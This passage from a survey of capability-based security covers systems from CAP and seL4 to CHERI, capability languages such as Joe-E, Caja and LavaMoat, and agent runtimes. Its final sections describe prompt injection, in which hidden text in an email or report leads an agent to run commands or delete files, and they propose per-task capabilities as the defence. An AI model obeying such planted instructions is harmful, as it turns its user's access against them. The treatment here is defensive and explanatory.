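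A "yes" means access could spread if every program along the way helped. This is a sensible worst case for agents, since hidden text might lead several of them to help an attacker. A "no" rules out only *de jure* transfers, in which the mailer gets the access right itself. Bishop proves a similar theorem for *de facto* transfers, such as the agent sending the mailer a copy of the text.

### Writing down who holds what

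An auditor first needs an accurate graph of who holds which capabilities at the start. In older capability systems such as KeyKOS and EROS, programs handed out capabilities as they ran, and an auditor had to study their code to work out who held what. *capDL* (Kuz, Klein and colleagues, 2010) introduced a language for recording this information for systems that run on the seL4 kernel.

A capDL file lists the objects in a system and then the capabilities that each of them contains. In one example, a network driver serves two clients. The first client's capability table has one entry:

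```
CLIENT1_cspace = { 1: DRIVER_aep (RW, badge: 1) }
```

Slot 1 contains a capability to the endpoint for communicating with the driver. The badge lets the driver distinguish this client from the other one. Memory that the client shares with the driver has separate entries under the client's page tables.

Developers can write a capDL file in advance and have a startup program create exactly the capabilities it lists. A debugging tool can also produce such a file from a running system, so an auditor can compare the plan with what exists. The auditor has to check that the file is complete, because seL4's *capDL Language Specification* also allows files that show only what one component can reach, and an auditor can't tell from such a file who else has access.

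If a server program provides the contracts, even a complete capDL file shows which programs can contact the server, but not which contracts the server will open for each of them. That information is in the server's own records.

### What the seL4 proof guarantees

An auditor can use a description of today's capabilities to work out the limits on tomorrow's only if the kernel enforces its rules correctly. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011) proved that the seL4 kernel does so for two properties. They start from a policy, a graph that sorts the system's objects into labeled groups and shows what each group may do to the others.

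- **Integrity** means that a call to the kernel changes only things that the policy lets the calling program change.
- **Authority confinement** means that the call doesn't give any program more authority than the policy allows.

The proof applies to the kernel's C code, and a computer checked it. It took about ten person-months, not counting the earlier work that had proved the kernel's code correct. Sewell and colleagues had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant model directly. They ran into trouble because one kernel call can correspond to several take-grant steps, and the conditions for those steps may not hold partway through the call.

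The proof is most useful for large programs that nobody can check line by line. For example, one device connects a terminal to one of two networks and must keep them apart. Its router is a full copy of Linux, but nobody has to examine that code because the proof limits what the router can change. A small manager program, however, can reach both networks and decides which one the router gets. The policy can't usefully limit a program with that much authority, so the developers have to verify its behavior separately.

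The policy must also put two programs in the same group if one can send capabilities to the other in messages. If the harness can pass capabilities to the helper that reads contract-a, for example, the proof limits what the two can do together but doesn't show that the helper is limited to contract-a. A separate launcher could set up the helper instead, but somebody would have to verify the launcher.

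Authority can also exist outside the capability tables. A program waiting to finish sending a message can do so without a second check of its capability. Sewell and colleagues count this as authority, but an auditor who read only the tables would miss it.

These theorems cover writing but not reading. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved, in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), that the kernel also controls the flow of information.

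According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the project's other documentation, the proofs rely on several assumptions:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its memory-address translation correctly.
- The handwritten assembly code and the code that starts the system are correct.
- Devices that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, don't interfere with the kernel.

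The project's developers have reviewed the low-level code by hand, and later proofs removed the need to trust the compiler. An auditor still has to check that the policy matches what the company intended, because the kernel would enforce a mistaken policy just as reliably.

### Finding out who was responsible

When something goes wrong, an auditor also needs to know who caused it. Ordinary logs record who did what and when, but Bucci and colleagues point out that they often omit who passed on the permission. In their example, Alice gives Bob access to a file. Bob then asks her to add Carol to the file's ACL, and she does. The log shows that Alice added Carol, but not that Bob asked her to. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has no record of who vouched for Carol. If Bob later asks Alice to remove Carol, Alice has to rely on memory to decide whether he is entitled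 to ask.

Plain capabilities can make this worse. If Alice gives Bob a copy of her own reference to Carol's service, Carol can't tell his requests from Alice's. Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, designed a protocol called Horton to fix this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. When Alice wants to share her access, she asks Carol for a separate reference for Bob.
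2. Carol creates an intermediary that labels every request sent through it as Bob's. She seals the reference to it so that only Bob can open it.
3. Alice passes the sealed reference to Bob.
4. Bob opens it and uses it. Carol can now hold him responsible for his requests, and can cut him off without affecting Alice.

The seal protects Bob from Alice, who in a simpler version could frame him by using his reference herself before passing it on. If Bob relays requests for someone else, Carol still attributes them to him, and he has to find out who was responsible for any misuse of his access.

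Assigning blame afterward is enough only when people can repair the damage. Miller, Donnelley and Karp give the example of a wiki, which can risk letting strangers edit its pages because the strangers can't alter the page history. But finding out who leaked a salary list doesn't undo the leak.

It is also unclear whom to blame for what an AI agent does. Bucci and colleagues say in their draft that an agent that exists for only seconds can never be the responsible party. They compare its identifier to the serial number of a car that hit yours, when you want to know who was driving. They suggest holding the person who assigned the task responsible, or perhaps the providers of the model and tools. But they also say that blaming the person seems unfair if the request was innocent and the agent did something harmful to fulfil it.

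Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, add that people increasingly paste their own access tokens into an agent's prompt, so an auditor can't reliably tell from the audit trail what the person did and what the agent did. They compared how explicitly several standards express delegation and how well delegations can be logged. In some, each request carries the whole chain of delegations, which both the agent and the service can read. In others, a central server can record each delegation it handles, and the agent sees only its own token. None of the standards hides the parties from whoever can read the chain, so they suggest using a fresh identifier for each delegation. An auditor then needs a separate record that links those identifiers to people or companies.

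## How have capability operating systems and hardware fared?

### Two university systems

The CAP computer at Cambridge was the first successful university project to build both the hardware and the software of a capability system. Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes started it in 1970, and from 1976 it ran as a research machine and a computing service for the university. *The Cambridge CAP Computer* (Levy, 1984) describes how the machine gave capabilities to procedures, the separate routines that make up a program. A running procedure could use up to sixteen lists of capabilities, and a call to a "protected procedure" replaced five of them. The called procedure could use its own lists and the arguments the caller passed, but not the caller's private lists. Most of the operating system consisted of protected procedures, and CAP needed no all-powerful mode to run them.

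CAP's overhead came largely from its tree of processes. Needham and Wilkes wanted every process to be able to supervise others, so a capability in a child process referred indirectly to one in its parent, and so on up to the top. A user program had to make four extra memory reads before it reached its data, although a cache of 64 registers avoided many of them. A capability also made sense only inside one process, so programs couldn't easily pass it to another. CAP ended up using only two levels of the tree, and its designers felt they had overemphasized it. Most of these problems came from the tree, which a capability system doesn't need.

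Hydra, an operating system kernel at Carnegie-Mellon University, ran on up to sixteen linked PDP-11 minicomputers. It too gave each procedure call its own set of capabilities. The caller could remove rights from the capabilities it passed, for example to stop the procedure from changing an object or keeping a reference to it after the call. But the PDP-11 had no hardware support for capabilities, so the kernel did all the checking in software. According to Levy's chapter *The Hydra System*, switching from one set of capabilities to another took over 35 milliseconds. Programmers who want fast programs will avoid such slow calls and end up writing large procedures with broad access, which per-call capabilities were meant to prevent.

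Hydra also used a lot of memory for small, short-lived objects. The median object held 46 bytes of data and six capabilities, and more than 98 percent of objects disappeared before the system moved them to disk. Carnegie-Mellon's programmers mostly preferred other systems, and the university dismantled the hardware in March 1980. Lampson and Sturgis wrote of their own earlier capability system that "a kernel is not the same thing as an operating system", and that they had badly underestimated the work needed to make the system usable by ordinary programmers. Levy quotes their explanation and thinks it fits Hydra as well.

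### IBM's two kinds of pointer

IBM delivered the System/38 in 1980 to businesses that wrote programs in COBOL and RPG III. Its capabilities were 16-byte pointers, which programs could store among ordinary data. Hidden tag bits, one for each 32-bit word of memory, kept programs from forging these pointers.

The designers offered two kinds of pointer because they wanted owners to be able to revoke access. Levy's chapter *The IBM System/38* explains the difference:

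- An authorized pointer contained access rights. Any process that received it could use it without a further check, for as long as the object existed, and nobody could revoke it.
- An unauthorized pointer only identified the object. At each use, the system looked up the user's permissions, so the owner could withdraw them later.

The unauthorized pointer is not a capability in the usual sense, because its effect depends on who is using it. It also made sharing awkward, because a user who passed on a tree of linked segments had to grant the recipient permission for each segment separately.

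IBM carried both kinds of pointer over to the AS/400, introduced in 1988, but soon removed authorized pointers because it came to see their permanence as a security risk. The system survives as IBM i, which REcon's *Control Flow Intergrity on IBM i* (2024) describes as crucial to telecommunications companies and financial institutions. It still relies on memory tags. So the early design that lasted longest in commercial use kept its unforgeable pointers but stopped letting a pointer grant access by itself. IBM's experience is evidence against capabilities that can't be revoked. It is weaker evidence against forwarders, which Redell had described in 1974 and which neither kind of pointer used.

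### Why the Intel 432 was slow

The failure of the Intel 432, a processor that Intel began developing in 1975, did the most damage to the reputation of capabilities. Almost everything in the 432, including processes and the physical processors, was an object that programs reached through capabilities. On small benchmarks it took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the period, and it sold badly.

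Robert Colwell studied the causes in a doctoral thesis at Carnegie-Mellon and in later work, using a simulator of the chip. Smotherman, in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, and Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, summarize the findings. Several of the causes had little to do with capabilities:

- The compiler put every function in its own protected environment, so each function call became a switch between environments. Weaknesses in the compiler cost 25 to 35 percent of the machine's throughput.
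- Poor choices in the instruction set cost another 5 to 10 percent. For example, an instruction could contain the constants 0 and 1 but no others.
- The chip had no data cache, no instruction cache and no registers for data. It kept going back to memory, and on the benchmarks it spent 25 to 40 percent of its time waiting.

Colwell and his coauthors also estimated how the 432 would perform with local registers, wider connections and other improvements. They still expected its style of object protection to slow it down by a factor of two to three. This large slowdown applies to a design that created a new protected environment for every procedure call, whether or not the programmer wanted one. On one benchmark, using unprotected calls where appropriate would have made the program 20 percent faster.

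Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because Intel "got some basic things wrong", not because it was object-oriented. Cantrill blames the object model, which he thinks took up so much of the chip, and presumably of the designers' attention and budget, that Intel left out the caches and registers. Colwell had found no evidence that lack of space forced Intel to shrink the 432's address cache, but Cantrill is referring to other parts. His explanation is plausible for a chip of that era, but the tradeoff would matter much less today, when a processor has room for an object model as well as caches and registers.

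People still disagree about how bad the Intel 432 was. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that a hobbyist built a new computer around the old chips, and that a benchmark run on it suggests the 432 didn't entirely deserve its reputation. But David Chisnall objected in a forum that the benchmark, which calculates pi, is almost all arithmetic and involves no memory management. It therefore hardly tests the part of the 432 that people blame.

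### KeyKOS and EROS

Tymshare designed KeyKOS to run programs for paying customers who distrusted each other, bill them accurately and never shut down. Its factories could confine untrusted programs, and it went into production on an IBM mainframe in January 1983. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, reports that the later version of the kernel had about 20,000 lines of C, and that some installations ran for more than three years without losing their work, even through power failures.

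The designers had learned to make switching cheap. Sending a message from one program to another took about 90 instructions on IBM's System/370 and under 500 processor cycles on a Motorola chip. Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, went further and wrote that KeyKOS consistently matched or beat the performance of the systems it replaced. The company's own later measurements were more mixed. Key Logic, which took over KeyKOS in 1985, built a prototype of Unix on top of it, called KeyNIX, and compared it with a Unix system based on another kernel, Mach 2.5:

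| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the process number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Start and end a process | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Load a new program | 151 per second | 12 per second |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second |
| Write and read a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

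Opening files was slow because the prototype ran a separate protected program for each file's record, which added four switches to the innermost loop. Bomberger and colleagues admitted this was a mistake and proposed putting a whole file system into one program. That would be faster, but a bug in that program could affect every file in the system. KeyKOS got its good disk result by saving changes in periodic snapshots of the whole machine instead of writing each file to disk. A system with ACLs could do the same, so the result isn't evidence in favor of capabilities.

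EROS brought the design to ordinary processors. Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999), in *EROS*, found that its basic operations, such as sending a message, took about as long as similar ones in Linux. They were this fast even though the designers put performance last of five priorities, according to slides by Shapiro and colleagues. Benchmarks of single operations don't show how fast a full application would run, but they make it hard to argue that capabilities are slow in general.

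Compatibility was harder to fix. Theodore Ts'o, a Linux developer, pointed out in 1999 that a capability version of `open()` needs an extra argument for the capability, as do the calls that delete files, rename files and accept connections. This breaks compatibility with POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. Shapiro noted on the same mailing list that a POSIX environment had already run on KeyKOS. Both points are correct. Old programs can run inside such an environment, and capabilities can limit what the whole environment reaches, but a program inside it still opens files by name and so still relies on ambient authority.

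KeyKOS did not spread far. A contributor to the online discussion *Questions about KeyKOS* recalls that the personal workstation version saw little use, and recommends looking at KeyKOS's descendants instead, especially seL4.

### seL4, Capsicum and Fuchsia

The seL4 kernel has attracted users who care especially about security because of its proofs. In a US military research program, Boeing used it on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers started with control of a less important part of the onboard computer but could not get from there into the flight systems. The carmaker Nio has since built seL4 into SkyOS, the operating system for its electric cars.

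Speed is no longer much of an objection to capability systems. In 2013, seL4's developers measured 301 cycles, or about 0.09 microseconds, for a one-way message between programs on an Intel desktop processor. But the remark by Lampson and Sturgis still applies, because seL4 is only a kernel. Users who want files, networking and device drivers have to add them, and many run a copy of Linux on top, which brings back ordinary accounts and ACLs inside that copy.

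Capsicum takes the opposite approach and adds capabilities to an existing Unix system. It has been part of FreeBSD by default since 2014. A program first opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter()`, after which the kernel refuses any request that uses a global name. The program can still open files inside a directory if it already has a descriptor for that directory and passes it along with the file's name. This is more or less the extra argument that Ts'o had expected, but programs can adopt it one at a time while the others run unchanged.

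Some programs take far more work to adapt to Capsicum than others. Capsicum's designers reported in 2010 that tcpdump, which records network traffic, needed changes to about ten lines, while the compression program gzip needed changes to about 400, or 16 percent of its code. The Chromium browser needed only about 100, because its developers had already divided it into separate processes. Even tcpdump had a problem after its small change. It could no longer look up the names of computers in capability mode, because the standard library opened files to do so. FreeBSD's developers have converted dozens of the programs that come with the system, but most other Unix software has never been adapted.

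Google's Fuchsia avoids this problem by starting from scratch. Its programs refer to kernel objects through handles, each with its own set of rights, and a new program can reach only what its creator supplies. Google began installing Fuchsia on its Nest Hub smart displays in 2021, which showed that a company could run a capability system on home devices without users noticing. Google cut the Fuchsia team in its 2023 layoffs, and by 2025 the system had not replaced Android or ChromeOS.

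### Capabilities as pointers in CHERI

CHERI, which SRI International and the University of Cambridge began developing in 2010, puts capabilities back into the processor. It mainly addresses memory errors in C and C++, in which a buggy program uses a pointer to read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else.

On a 64-bit CHERI processor, a pointer takes up 128 bits instead of 64. It contains the address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading, writing or executing. A separate tag bit shows whether the pointer is genuine, much as on the System/38. Suppose a program creates a 100-byte buffer and then, through a bug, tries to write byte 101. An ordinary processor would overwrite whatever comes next in memory, but CHERI compares the address with the pointer's bounds and stops the program. A program can derive a pointer with narrower bounds or fewer permissions,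 but no instruction lets it widen the bounds or add permissions.

Existing software needs few changes to run on CHERI. In 2021 a Cambridge-led project adapted about six million lines of C and C++ for a desktop system and had to change only 0.026 percent of them. The researchers estimated that memory protection, combined with dividing programs into compartments, would have mitigated about 74 percent of the past vulnerabilities they examined. Microsoft's security staff estimated that CHERI, with other protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. Both estimates come from reviewing old bugs, not from attacks on machines in use. CHERI also doesn't help when a program misuses a pointer it is allowed to have. The main overhead is that pointers take up twice the space, so programs with many of them need more memory and fill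 the processor's caches sooner.

Revocation is the weak point of hardware designs of this kind, and Heiser describes it as hard. If a program frees the 100-byte buffer and the system gives the same memory to another part of the program, an old pointer to it still has a valid tag. A remedy called Cornucopia sets freed memory aside, sweeps the rest of memory for pointers to it, clears their tags, and only then allows reuse. Redell had worried that copies could move during such a search. Cornucopia does most of the sweep while the program runs, then pauses it briefly to recheck the pages that have changed. On standard benchmarks, the sweeps added less than 2 percent to running time on average and 8.9 percent in the worst case. They make memory safe to reuse, but Alice would still need something like a forwarder to withdraw one person's access without affecting everyone else's.

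Arm built a full-speed CHERI processor, Morello, as a research prototype and began sending out boards in 2022, but it was never for general sale. CHERI may reach the market sooner in small devices. In CHERIoT, a version for microcontrollers that began at Microsoft, the processor checks whether memory has been freed each time a program loads a pointer to it. The British company SCI Semiconductor has announced CHERIoT chips under the name ICENI, and Codasip offers a larger CHERI processor design for other manufacturers to license.

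### File pickers that grant access

Many people already use something like a capability when they choose a file. Since 2011, macOS has been able to run an application in a sandbox with no general access to the user's documents. The application gets files through a system dialog, much like the word processor in the Habitat Chronicles example. Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux applications, has a similar file chooser. Android and iOS have photo pickers that let an app receive a few pictures without getting access to the whole collection.

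The approach works less well when a task involves files that the user didn't pick. A video player may need the subtitles stored next to a film, and a backup program needs nearly every file. Such applications have to ask for a whole folder or for traditional broad access. An application that reopens yesterday's documents also needs to save its permission, so one click can grant access for a long time.

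The main alternative is to ask people to approve a list of permissions, which has worked poorly in tests. In a 2012 Berkeley study of Android users, only 17 percent paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and 3 percent of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The study didn't test file pickers, so it can't show that people understand those better. But a picker requires less understanding, because people only have to know which file they want.

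### Which failures count against capabilities

IBM's authorized pointers are the clearest failure of the capability model itself, at least in its simplest form, where nobody can revoke a capability. This is a security risk, but supporting revocation adds overhead, whether through a forwarder, a kernel record or a sweep through memory. The model also adds overhead in CHERI, whose pointers are larger because they store authority next to an address.

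It is less clear how far capabilities caused the slow switching in Hydra and KeyNIX. Both systems were divided into many small protected parts, and an ACL system divided as finely would have to switch between them just as often. But capabilities make such a design attractive, so they are partly responsible when it turns out slow. Hydra also ran on hardware with no special support for it, and KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 later made switching much faster.

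CAP's process tree and the 432's compiler were engineering mistakes. Capsicum has spread slowly because of compatibility problems, which mainly affect existing software, though that is nearly all the software people want to run. Fuchsia's limited reach seems to be due more to Google's priorities than to any known defect in its handles, and Morello was never meant to be a product.

These judgments can't be very precise, because each system differed from its rivals in many ways at once. Colwell made the same complaint about the 432, which cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars. He said computer designers never get to build a machine twice with only one choice changed.

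## How have capability languages and runtimes fared?

An operating system can limit a process's access, but one process often runs hundreds of packages by different authors, all with the same authority. In a capability-safe language, code can affect the world only through references it was given, so limits apply inside the program.

### What a language has to remove

Suppose a program uses a downloaded package to count the words in a contract. In JavaScript, the package could take either a file path or an object:

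```js
// Before: the package opens the file itself
import { readFileSync } from "node:fs";
export function countWords(path) {
  return readFileSync(path, "utf8").split(/\s+/).length;
}

// After: the caller passes an object that reads one file
export function countWords(contract) {
  return contract.read().split(/\s+/).length;
}
```

The second version needs only the contract, but in ordinary JavaScript it could still import the file library and read the salary list. The language or its runtime has to block that import, along with every other way to reach something the caller didn't pass in. Java has many of these, as Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, found when they designed a capability-safe subset of it:

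| Java feature | What code could do with it | Rule in Joe-E |
|---|---|---|
| Library calls such as `new File(path)` | open any file the program can | only an approved part of the library is available |
| Native methods, written in another language | forge references or ignore Java's other rules | no defining them |
| Reflection, which lets code inspect other code | read another object's private fields | no access to the unsafe parts |
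| Static fields, which all code shares | pass references to unrelated code | constant, unchangeable values only |
| Exceptions | carry a reference to code that shouldn't have it | unchangeable contents only |
| Catching serious errors, and `finally` blocks | use an object that an error interrupted halfway through a change | neither is allowed |

The rule on exceptions covers a leak that is easy to miss. Suppose Alice calls Bob, who lends Chuck a private capability. If Chuck throws an exception containing the capability and Bob doesn't catch it, Alice receives the exception and the capability with it.

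Choosing the approved part of a library is called taming. An object for one file should give access only to that file, but Java's `getParentFile()` lets code start from any file and reach the whole disk. Java also has a constructor that takes a directory and the path of a file inside it, but if the directory is null, the path can point anywhere. Joe-E leaves out the method and wraps the constructor in a check.

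Capability safety doesn't usually limit computation. Untrusted Joe-E code with no references can still use up memory or run forever.

### E

E, which Miller and others developed from the late 1990s, was the model for most later capability languages. It had no mutable global variables and no threads that shared memory. Programmers had to learn a new language and could use a Java library only if someone had blocked the parts of it that broke capability rules.

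The company Combex used E to build CapDesk, a desktop that gave each application only the files its user chose, and the DarpaBrowser, an experimental web browser. The browser's designers assumed that the code for displaying pages might be malicious, so they gave that code very little authority. According to Miller, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored a security review of all three. Wagner and Dean Tribble, a longtime collaborator of Miller's, published the review in 2002. According to Mettler and colleagues, they found that the taming list had accidentally allowed some Java methods that broke the capability rules.

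A researcher on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, raised a different objection in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*. The trusted part of the browser has to become about as complex as the display code to stop malicious display code from misrepresenting an honest page. The researcher doubted that this made the browser much safer.

E never gained many users, but JavaScript's promises, which stand for results that haven't arrived yet, descend partly from it.

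### Joe-E

Mettler and colleagues made Joe-E a subset of Java because they thought programmers would be more willing to use part of a language they knew than to learn a new one. A checker reads the source one file at a time and reports violations like compiler errors. Ordinary Java tools then compile and run the program. Because the checks happen before the program runs, they should not slow it down much, though the paper gives no benchmarks.

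One of its examples is a plugin that decodes images. The plugin receives an array of bytes, returns a picture, and may not store anything that changes. A malicious plugin could return the wrong picture, but it couldn't write a file, use the network or remember anything from one image to the next. A reviewer can confirm this from the plugin's interface without reading its code.

The Joe-E team converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E and built Waterken, a server that runs web applications from developers who don't trust each other. Waterken had about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java, and reviewers still had to check the Java line by line. The team reviewed Waterken's security itself, using Joe-E's guarantees, so the review is not independent evidence.

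Losing `finally` bothered the programmers less than expected. However, most existing Java code broke the rules, and the tamed library was small. The team called taming a substantial weakness because it was slow and one mistake could undo the guarantees. They also expected most programmers to need training in capability design.

Joe-E remained a research language. Few programs used Java's own mechanism for restricting code, the security manager, and Java's developers permanently disabled it in 2025.

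### Caja

Google began Caja in 2007 so that a website could run other people's JavaScript inside its own pages. Browsers can isolate such code in a separate frame, but the page and the frame can then exchange only messages. Caja let a page pass objects directly to the code it hosted.

*Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) describes a "cajoler" that rejected dangerous JavaScript code and added checks to the rest. Each module got its own global variables and could reach only the objects that the page supplied as "imports". JavaScript normally lets any code add properties to an object, so two modules could use even a harmless shared object to communicate. Caja therefore froze the objects that all modules shared.

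Programmers lost `eval`, which runs text as code, and some uses of `this`, which refers to the current object. A stricter version called Cajita removed `this` entirely, but then had to create a separate function for every method of every new object. Awad (2008) called creating these functions Cajita's main performance problem in *Cajita optimization strategy proposal*.

Caja was popular for a while. Ben Laurie, one of Caja's designers, said it had suddenly gained 275 million users when Yahoo adopted it for My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail (Willison, 2008, *Posts tagged caja*). Those were users of Yahoo's services, most of whom would never have heard of Caja. Google also used Caja in Apps Script, which lets people add small programs to their documents. In 2011 Miller wrote that Caja's newer core, Secure ECMAScript (SES), in most ways protected code within one page better than browsers protected websites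 from each other.

Researchers kept finding ways out:

- Firefox had a bug that let code modify objects that Caja had locked, Mozilla (2015) disclosed.
- A wrapper around one of Google's own libraries let hosted code call functions on the surrounding page, according to Reid (2016), in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31*.
- A researcher at the security company Securitum earned three bounties from Google. Caja blocked dangerous names but missed other ways of spelling them. Google's fix missed a newer spelling, and a Google demonstration site was still running the old version.
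- Browsers added new ways to run text as code, which SES didn't recognize. Reid (2017), in *Caja Security Advisory 2017-11-14*, called this a "complete breach".
- Caja renamed forbidden page elements to make them harmless, but renaming some of them caused the browser to treat their text as active content (Reid (2019), in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, has the details).

These attacks all exploited the layer that turned JavaScript and the browser into a capability system, so they did not disprove the idea that references can carry authority. Anyone who adds capabilities to an existing language needs such a layer, and new browser features can break it. After the 2017 breach, Caja's developers switched to parsing all code and accepting only features they understood.

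In the 2020 discussion *Caja performance recommendations*, Kevin Reid said SES made JavaScript significantly slower and advised new projects to use browser frames, while Miller called the overhead negligible. Neither gave measurements. Google stopped maintaining Caja on January 31, 2021, saying it had not kept up with research on web security.

### Hardened JavaScript and malicious packages

Some of Caja's ideas became part of JavaScript. According to *Google Caja*, a former team member's account, Miller persuaded the language's standards committee to add `Object.freeze`, which prevents changes to an object. SES continued as Hardened JavaScript, with funding from the blockchain company Agoric. In Hardened JavaScript, a program first calls `lockdown()`, which removes unsafe features and freezes the built-in objects. It can then run code in compartments, each with its own global variables and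 only the powers the program provides.

LavaMoat, from the cryptocurrency wallet company MetaMask, uses compartments to limit packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. A policy file lists the global functions and other packages that each package may use. In *Supply chain attacks*, Halltari and Obici show part of MetaMask's policy, which lets one package write to the console and read the website's name, among other things. LavaMoat can draft the policy from the packages' code, so an update that newly needs network access is easy to notice. *NodeShield* (2025), which presents another defense, calls LavaMoat a prominent industry tool.

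Any authority the policy grants a package is ambient within that package. If a package may use the general web request function, every line of its code can contact any site the browser permits.

Halltari and Obici of the security firm OtterSec reviewed LavaMoat in 2024 and found two flaws. One let a malicious package escape its policy while LavaMoat was combining the packages into one file. The other let code recover browser functions that LavaMoat had removed, by getting fresh copies from a new frame. Together the flaws defeated the protection completely, and a compromised package could have taken encrypted keys from a MetaMask wallet. MetaMask fixed the first flaw in under two days. The second was harder to fix, and MetaMask proposed a change to web standards to deal with it.

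There is little evidence that this approach has prevented real attacks. In 2018, someone gained control of the npm package event-stream and used it to steal from users of the Copay bitcoin wallet. Miller argued on the mailing list *Google Caja Discuss* that least authority would have prevented the theft. This is plausible, since a package for processing streams of data doesn't need a wallet's keys. But the malicious code worked by changing another package's file while Copay's developers were building the wallet, so they would have had to restrict their build tools as well.

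On September 8, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of `debug` and other popular packages that replaced the payment addresses in cryptocurrency transactions. OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* goes too far in saying that malware in a package can't compromise an application that uses LavaMoat, given what the firm's own reviewers found in 2024. MetaMask credited several layers of defense with protecting its wallet, so the incident doesn't show whether LavaMoat made a difference. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Metamask/Sdk package* (2025) records that MetaMask's kit for other developers was indirectly exposed. LavaMoat can protect a website that uses the kit only if the site's developers have also installed LavaMoat.

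### WebAssembly's system interface

WebAssembly is a low-level code format that programs in C, Rust and many other languages can compile to. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and can do calculations, but for anything else it has to call functions supplied by its host, the program that runs it. A C program with a pointer error can still corrupt its own data, but it can't forge a pointer into the host's memory.

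The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions. The following command runs a program with access to one directory, using the Wasmtime runtime:

```
wasmtime run --dir=contracts summarize.wasm
```

The program starts with a handle to the `contracts` directory and opens files through it, as in Capsicum. The runtime rejects paths that lead outside the directory. WASI 0.2, released in 2024, added network sockets. A program needs a network handle to connect, but a standard function supplies a default one. The host decides which addresses the program can reach.

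WASI's C library brings back some ambient authority to support older programs. When a program calls `open()` with a path, the library looks for a granted directory that matches, so all code in the module can name any file in any granted directory. Hosts also usually provide the time and random numbers without requiring a handle.

In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that standard benchmarks compiled to WebAssembly ran on average 45 percent slower than native code in Firefox and 55 percent slower in Chrome. They measured the whole WebAssembly system, so the handles may not have caused the slowdown, and compilers have improved since. In 2024, Wasmtime's developers disclosed a flaw in how its Windows version checked file names. It missed unusual spellings of some device names, so a program with access to any directory could also open devices such as serial ports.

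### Cloudflare's bindings

A program in the cloud often gets a secret key as a string and sends it with each request to a storage service. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code, can provide a usable object instead, called a binding. The developer names a storage bucket in a configuration file, and the program receives an object for it:

```js
const contract = await env.CONTRACTS.get("contract-a");
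```

The program never sees a key, so it can't print one in a log or send one to an attacker. Cloudflare's Kenton Varda also argues that bindings prevent a common confused deputy attack, in which someone gives a server a web address and the server opens it with its own authority. With a binding, a web address alone doesn't give access to the bucket. The argument is convincing for the bucket itself, but it comes from the company, and Cloudflare has not measured how many attacks bindings prevent.

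A binding usually covers a whole bucket, so code that needs one contract can read every contract in the bucket. Workers can also normally reach any public website through the global function `fetch()`. Since March 2025, any module in a Worker can import `env`, which is convenient but makes the bindings ambient within the Worker. Workers usually still hold keys for outside services as strings.

### Runtimes for agent tools

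Most agent products rely on containers or other operating-system sandboxes, but some newer runtimes use the methods above. Microsoft released Wassette in August 2025 to run agent tools as WebAssembly components. A tool starts without access to files or the network, and the user can grant it particular directories or websites. In September 2025, Cloudflare described a way for a harness to run code that a model has just written in a new, isolated Worker. The harness chooses the bindings and can turn off general internet access. (Researchers have also had agents write code in Scala 3, whose compiler can track capabilities.)

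If the task is to compare two supplier contracts, the harness could give the new Worker a separate object for reading each contract and one for writing the summary. A binding to the company's whole contracts bucket would be easier to set up, but the code could then read every contract. With Wassette, a tool allowed to read the contracts and contact one website could send the contracts to that website, unless the user granted those permissions to separate tools.

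Most public accounts of both runtimes come from their makers, who describe how the isolation works but have not published tests of how well it limits prompt injection.

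## Why might capabilities suit AI agents, and why might they not?

A few agent runtimes give agents capabilities, but most agents still work through an ordinary account, often their user's own. Some of the arguments for switching to capabilities are stronger than others.

### Agents that last for seconds

An ACL must name every subject it admits, and agents may be too numerous and short-lived to name. Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* describes a hypothetical company whose 100 employees use three AI products and together start 3,000 agents a day. Bucci and colleagues think that constantly adding and deleting list entries for such agents is impractical. They expect services to use a longer-lived identity instead, such as the account of whoever wrote the prompt, which gives the agent all of that person's access.

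With access control lists, getting permission to edit the lists is harder than keeping up with the number of agents. A program that launches 3,000 agents a day starts one about every 29 seconds, and it can edit lists far faster than that. But it would need the right to edit every list involved, and some of those lists belong to other companies. With capabilities, the program only needs some access of its own to pass on.

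### One account, several sources of instructions

An agent reads text from many sources and acts on all of it with the same authority. Suppose it has tools for reading email, querying a database and running commands. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, points out that hidden text in an email can then trigger a command, because nothing restricts a request prompted by an email to the email tools. Semgrep proposes that agents request capabilities for each task. An agent summarizing quarterly reports would request a capability to read one folder until a set time. If it then tried to follow an instruction in a report to delete all files, the server would refuse, because the agent would have no capability for deleting.

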